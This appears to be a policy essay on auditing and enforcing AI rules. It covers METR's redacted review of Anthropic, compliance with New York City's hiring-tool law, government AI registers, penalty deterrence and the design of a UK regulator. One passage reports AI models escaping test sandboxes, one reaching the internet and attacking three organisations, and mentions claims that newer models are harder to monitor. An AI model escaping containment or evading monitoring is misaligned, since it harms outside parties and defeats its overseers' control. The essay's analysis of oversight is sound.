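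Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a developer meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

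METR could also see when each model became available to Anthropic's employees. Outsiders see only release dates, so they don't know about models that the company uses for months before release or never releases.

METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. A reviewer in that position can find a mistake in the company's measurements but will have trouble finding a danger the company never measured.

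#### What the redactions hid

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The public can check part of this because METR published its analysis of an index that combines many test scores. Progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

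METR also relied on evidence beyond the index, most of which is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis. That analysis would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

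Anthropic's reason for withholding the details was that they could help other developers do research faster. This is a better reason than embarrassment, since publishing them could increase the risk that METR was studying. But an outsider who suspects that the true figure is 1.3 has no way to check. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

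METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A standard should require at least this much disclosure. It should also require that the full text be sent to a public authority required to keep trade secrets confidential, so that someone other than the developer and its reviewer can check the reasoning.

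#### How independent is the reviewer?

In an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed the review to appear without redactions. Such a veto does harm even if the company never uses it, because readers who see three favourable reviews can't know whether the company blocked an unfavourable fourth.

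Anthropic announced in October that METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

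METR's record answers part of this. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the risks of automated research. It criticised, among other things, the small sample and the framing of a staff survey. A captured reviewer would be very unlikely to publish such criticism. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic redo the survey or hold back a model.

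Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but METR had to decide for itself what good evidence would look like. Until there are settled methods and standardised claims, an audit opinion on a frontier model will depend heavily on which auditor gives it.

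### What a standard must say about checking

Auditing the benefit tool is much easier, because the auditor can compare each decision with the eligibility rules. The standard must still specify seven things, or the provider will decide them in its contract with the auditor.

| Subject | Possible clause for the benefit tool |
|---|---|
| Competence | The team includes someone who has tested similar software and someone who has decided housing benefit claims |
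| Independence and pay | A public authority assigns the auditor; the provider pays a fixed fee in advance; nobody on the team holds shares in the provider, has worked for it in the past three years or sells it advice |
| Access | The auditor can use the tool itself and see the logs, the risk file and the raw test results, and can interview staff in private; the provider answers requests within five working days |
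| Sample | The auditor draws its own cases from the agency's files and keeps them secret until the test |
| Report format | For each claim: the evidence, the finding, and anything the auditor asked for and did not get |
| Disclosure | The authority gets the full report, and the public gets a version that marks each redaction, with the reason and its effect on the findings; the provider has no veto |
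| Disagreement | Both sides state their positions in writing, and the authority decides within 30 days; until then, the agency does not use the tool for the claims in dispute |

Paying the auditor is the hardest of these to get right. If the provider picks the auditor, an auditor who fails too many products will lose customers. Having an authority assign the auditor removes that incentive, but someone still has to pay for the audit. An audit as long as METR's, at €3,000 a week, would cost about €80,000. That is about €270 per agency for a provider that sells to 300 agencies, but it could exceed the price of the tool for one that sells to a single small town. The standard could tie the length of the audit to the number of families affected, as long as the auditor can always run some cases.

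The last clause will matter more often than it may seem. The provider's trial passed narrowly, with an upper bound of 0.49% against a limit of 0.5%. The auditor might read the files and find one more wrongful refusal, of a hotel worker whose seasonal contract the provider's caseworkers misread. The upper bound would then rise to 0.52%, and the tool would fail. The provider would say the contract was ambiguous, and it might be right. Under EU law it could appeal if a notified body refused a certificate on such grounds, but its tool is on the internal control route. If it hired the auditor voluntarily, it could ignore the finding and sign its declaration of conformity.

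## Compliance once the rules apply

After the provider signs its declaration and the agency starts using the benefit tool, someone has to check whether both comply with the rules. The EU has no compliance record for high-risk systems yet, because the duties begin in December 2027. Similar duties took effect earlier in New York City, Canada, Britain and the US federal government, and researchers and auditors have tried to count who complied.

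### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect in July 2023. It requires an employer to have the tool audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large compliance check. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

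| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for shops and warehouses.

These figures don't establish that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One weights the score at 40% and each of two interviews at 30%, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 30% and each interview at 35%, so it doesn't. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their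 tool, and they don't have to tell anyone the result.

An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no tool, or a tool outside the law's definition. It may also not know about the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this *null compliance*. An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

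Employers also had a good reason not to publish bad results, because a low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine. Of 386 published ratios, only nine were below the four-fifths level that US agencies treat as a warning sign. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

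A later and wider search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits, with 116 in 44 reports up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the 2% figure isn't a violation rate either. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of audits. Some companies posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results.

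Gerchick and colleagues also show that missing data can hide a low impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8. If it also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the true rate for women is 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

#### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

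The city's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP, relied mainly on complaints. The auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes the department as saying it had received no complaints by September 2024. The lack of complaints is very weak evidence of compliance, since rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

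The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data. The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

All 32 companies in the review came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review could not reach companies that had published nothing, so an employer that ignored the law was safer from the department than one that honestly tried to follow it.

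*Null Compliance* interprets the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it got so few complaints or set up a way to find violations without them. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had hardly looked for any.

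According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money, staff and technical capacity. Levine can issue subpoenas, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools now. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, as reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

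More inspectors will help, but they will still have to prove, one employer at a time, how much weight a hiring manager gave to a score. Changing the duty would take fewer resources. The rules could require every employer that uses any screening software to file a one-page statement that names the software and, if the employer thinks no audit is due, explains why. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself. The inspector would still have to show that the employer had the software, but a vendor's customer list would usually be enough. The EU's registration of exempt high-risk systems works roughly this way.

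### Governments that check themselves

Public bodies have less reason than companies to hide their software, and no trade secrets to protect. Their records are still incomplete.

#### Canada

Federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, which are scored questionnaires. Since 2023, they have had to do so before launching a system and also publish the peer review findings, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into compliance, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

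The published assessments are useful. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, for example, has detailed results for tools that help process privately sponsored refugee applications. But the law professor Teresa Scassa suggests in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the assessments meant to be on the portal are there.

Counting the missing assessments would require a list of every system that needs one. Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, comes closest. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all its entries and counted 409 systems in 42 institutions. But this total can't simply be compared with the number of assessments, because 86% of the registered systems are for internal use and the directive covers only systems that help to make administrative decisions, which excludes, for example, a program that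 summarises meetings.

The fields that Das and colleagues list include each system's purpose, developer, data sources and status, but not a link to its impact assessment, which Scassa had suggested. Das and colleagues also found that entries rarely explain how much discretion officials keep or how they handle uncertain results, so a family refused a benefit through a registered tool would learn that the tool exists but not how to challenge it.

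The government built the register partly from answers to members of parliament and requests under the access to information law, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Six years after the directive took effect, the centre of government still had to use old correspondence to work out which AI systems its departments were running. A second version is due by the end of 2026. One extra column, stating whether the directive applies and either linking to the assessment or explaining why there is none, would let anyone quickly count the missing assessments.

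#### The United Kingdom

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies record what a tool does, why they use it, what data it needs and how people oversee it. The government publishes the records, and made them compulsory for central departments in February 2024. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the requirement began. A batch of records followed within weeks, and in March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the total had reached 33 by that January. Departments have added more since.

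The duty is government policy, not law, and a department that publishes nothing is not fined. Press coverage and a parliamentary committee seem to have achieved more than the instruction itself. This outside scrutiny may be enough for a few prominent departments, but journalists are unlikely to check several hundred smaller public bodies every year.

#### US federal agencies

The White House budget office first gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects rights or safety, and allowed extensions of up to a year. In April 2025 a new administration replaced those instructions with memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI and gave agencies until 3 April 2026, sixteen months after the first deadline. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

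An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the safeguards unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must find in writing that a safeguard would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. This design is sensible because it creates a written record of each failure to comply and names the official who allowed it. Its weakness is that the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver.

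The waivers are also only as complete as the list of systems. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it examined. New York City has the same problem. According to City & State (2026), a 2026 state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI use.

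### The tools of supervision

An authority that wants to do better than this has seven main options. Suppose it suspects that the benefit tool is refusing delivery riders who are paid by the day.

The authority and the riders' union can learn from a *public register* that the agency uses the tool. The register costs little, but the agency writes its own entry. The authority can use a *document request* to demand the hazard register and check whether anyone reopened entry H-07 after the eleven successful appeals. This works well for catching missing or backdated records, but not for catching a neat file that describes the tool wrongly.

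The authority needs an *inspection* for that, in which its own staff run riders' applications through the tool. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities will have access to the documentation and data of high-risk systems. They can demand the source code only if other checks have not been enough and they need it to assess conformity.

*Incident reports* alert the authority to problems it would not have looked for. Once the high-risk duties begin, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so unequal treatment of riders could qualify. It is less clear whether one wrongful refusal would qualify, or whether eleven would. Guidance could set a threshold,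 such as more than three successful appeals with the same cause in three months, which the provider already uses as its trigger for reopening H-07.

*Whistleblowers* can reveal facts that appear in no file, such as that caseworkers confirm the tool's refusals in bulk on Friday afternoons. EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act against retaliation since August 2026, but a caseworker may still hesitate if the agency could guess who spoke. The Commission has drafted procedural rules for its own cases against AI systems. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the draft's safeguards for access to the file but asks for better protection of third parties who provide information. These aims conflict because an accused company needs to read the evidence to defend itself, and the evidence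 may identify the informant.

A *correction order* requires the provider to repair, restrict or withdraw the tool. It helps the riders most because it can stop the wrongful refusals within days. A *fine* comes last and mainly affects what other providers do.

### The AI Office and the two laboratories

The AI Act's first real use of these tools is on frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

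Within weeks, in August, the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

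In October the AI Office sent both companies requests about these incidents. It had judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

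By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. A spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the main legal obstacle, which is that the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests. The Commission may argue that they reveal a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covered this dispute in October.

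The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it should not help a company that was testing a model it already sold. A company testing an unreleased model has a stronger argument. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase describes planned trials of a system in its intended setting, not an agent's escape from a sandbox. The legislators probably never imagined such an escape. A court may well decide that the exemption applies, although it would be odd to make a developer assess the risks of a model used by paying customers while exempting one that broke into other companies' computers from the laboratory.

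The case also shows how dependent the AI Office is on what developers tell it, since both companies disclosed the incidents themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society organisations and researchers ask EU leaders to give the Office the means to verify developers' claims about computation and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where needed. Verification seems more urgent than enforcement, because large fines for disclosed incidents would discourage companies from disclosing them if the Office had no way to detect undisclosed ones.

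### Authorities that are still getting ready

The AI Office supervises a handful of large developers, and national authorities will have to supervise everyone else, including the benefit tool's provider. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. When the AI Board met on 18 November 2026, member states were still comparing their first experiences of market surveillance.

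Naming an authority is easier than giving it enough staff to inspect systems. Suppose a country has 1,000 high-risk systems on its market, and its authority employs five people who can test software. If each of them can finish four thorough inspections a year, the authority can inspect 20 systems a year, or 2%, and would need 50 years to inspect them all.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027, so the public has had no official account of them in the law's first year.

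Outsiders have used the published frameworks, however. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nobody outside the company could have raised the question without the duty to publish, but OpenAI had written the disputed wording and could change it.

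South Korea's AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government promised not to impose any for at least a year after the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It also planned to limit investigations during that time to exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The pause on fines is fair to firms that are still learning what the law means. Limiting investigations is harder to defend, because the ministry could have used the year to inspect a random sample of companies, publish the common mistakes and find out which clauses companies did not understand.

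### When compliance pays

Suppose it costs a firm €30,000 to comply, and the fine for not complying is €300,000. A firm that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is larger than the cost:

chance of a fine × €300,000 > €30,000, so the chance must exceed 10%

The table applies the same calculation to the maximum fines in four laws, with compliance costing 30,000 dollars or euros.

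| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | $547,500 for one violation every day for a year | 5.5% |
| EU, high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million, or 3% of turnover if that is higher; less for small firms with high-risk systems | 0.2% or less |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 3% |
| South Korea | About $20,000 | None is high enough |

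In South Korea, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than comply, even if it were certain to be caught once. California's figure overstates how well its penalty deters violations, because SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, whose safety work costs far more than $30,000. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

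The actual chance of a fine is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspector notices the violation and the authority then imposes the fine. New York's department found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. If an authority inspected 2% of firms and its inspectors were no better than that, and it fined every violation they noticed, the chance would be:

2% × 1/17 ≈ 0.12%

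A fine of €300,000 would then cost the firm about €350 on average. The fine would have to be about €25 million to make compliance worth €30,000 to the firm.

Setting fines that high, as the EU's maximum nearly does, has limited effect because authorities and courts rarely impose the maximum for a missing assessment. Nor should they, since it would bankrupt a small provider that had made an honest mistake. Firms know the maximum is unlikely and discount the threat. In New York, the Comptroller found that enforcement actions were rare. In Europe, the Commission had fined neither OpenAI nor Anthropic by 6 December 2026.

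Raising the chance of getting caught is more promising. If the authority inspected 15% of firms and noticed 80% of the violations there, the chance of a fine would be 12%, and a fine of €300,000 would be enough. Full inspections of 15% of 1,000 systems would take about 38 inspectors, but many violations can be found without a laboratory. A clerk can check whether every registered system has an assessment on file, and a script can check whether last year's audit has expired. Engineers could then focus on the systems that look suspicious or could do the most damage.

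The authority should also draw part of its sample from firms that have filed nothing. Otherwise, as in New York, only firms that publish face any real risk of a fine.

Money is not the only thing firms consider. Many obey laws because they are laws, and a welfare agency would want to avoid bad press about its tool. An order to withdraw a tool can also cost more than a fine. If the benefit tool earns its provider €2 million a year, a three-month withdrawal costs €500,000 in revenue. The calculation is most useful for predicting what the least scrupulous firm will do, and that firm can undercut the others.

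### One regulator or many

Britain is still deciding who should do this work. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. The committee had held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions.

The committee's main complaint is that British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, so the duties fall on users, who often can't see how the system works. Developers can see how it works, but the committee says they have too much freedom to pass liability on to users. Like the Commons business committee, it also objects that regulators cannot test a system before release or stop a dangerous one. It wants duties at every stage of the supply chain, graded by risk, with some uses banned and others allowed only with prior approval. The regulator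 would receive complaints, monitor harms, issue codes of practice and punish violations, according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

A British family that the benefit tool wrongly refused could today appeal to a tribunal and complain to an ombudsman about how the council treated it. It could also approach the data protection regulator about its records and the equality regulator about discrimination. None of these bodies is responsible for the tool as a whole, so the tribunal could restore the family's benefit while the tool went on refusing others for the same reason.

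Successive British governments have preferred to leave AI to the existing regulators, and there is a serious case for that. These regulators know the risks in their fields, such as which doses of a medicine are dangerous or what a bank can fake. A wrongful refusal does the same damage whether software or a clerk made it, so it seems strange to have different authorities handle the two. A new body would take years to build and would compete with existing regulators for the few engineers willing to work for a public salary.

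Supporters of lighter duties add that every assessment costs money, which a large company can spare more easily than a start-up, and that a short list of duties is easier to enforce than a long one. The committee partly agrees, and wants fewer and less demanding requirements for low-risk systems and no unjustified burdens on business.

New York's experience supports parts of both positions. The misrouted calls support having one place to complain, with staff who recognise an AI complaint. The city also split responsibility between authorities, with its own department demanding the statistics and a federal agency responsible for any discrimination they might reveal. But the city already had technical experts whom its inspectors could have consulted and didn't. Moving those experts to a new agency would not have changed that, though requiring an expert to sign every review might have.

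Britain would probably do best with a central body that has a limited job. It would take complaints and pass them on, run a testing laboratory that the other regulators must use for technical findings, and have the powers over developers that no sector regulator could sensibly hold, including the power to stop a release. The sector regulators would set the pass levels in their own fields and deal with the firms they already know. For the benefit tool, the ministry responsible for housing benefit would decide how many wrongful refusals are too many, and the central laboratory would measure how many there are.

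The bill would still have to define which systems are covered without leaving the answer to each firm's private judgement. A single regulator with a hundred engineers and the power to impose large fines could not enforce New York's definition much better than the city's department did, because it too could not tell whether anything was missing from an empty web page.
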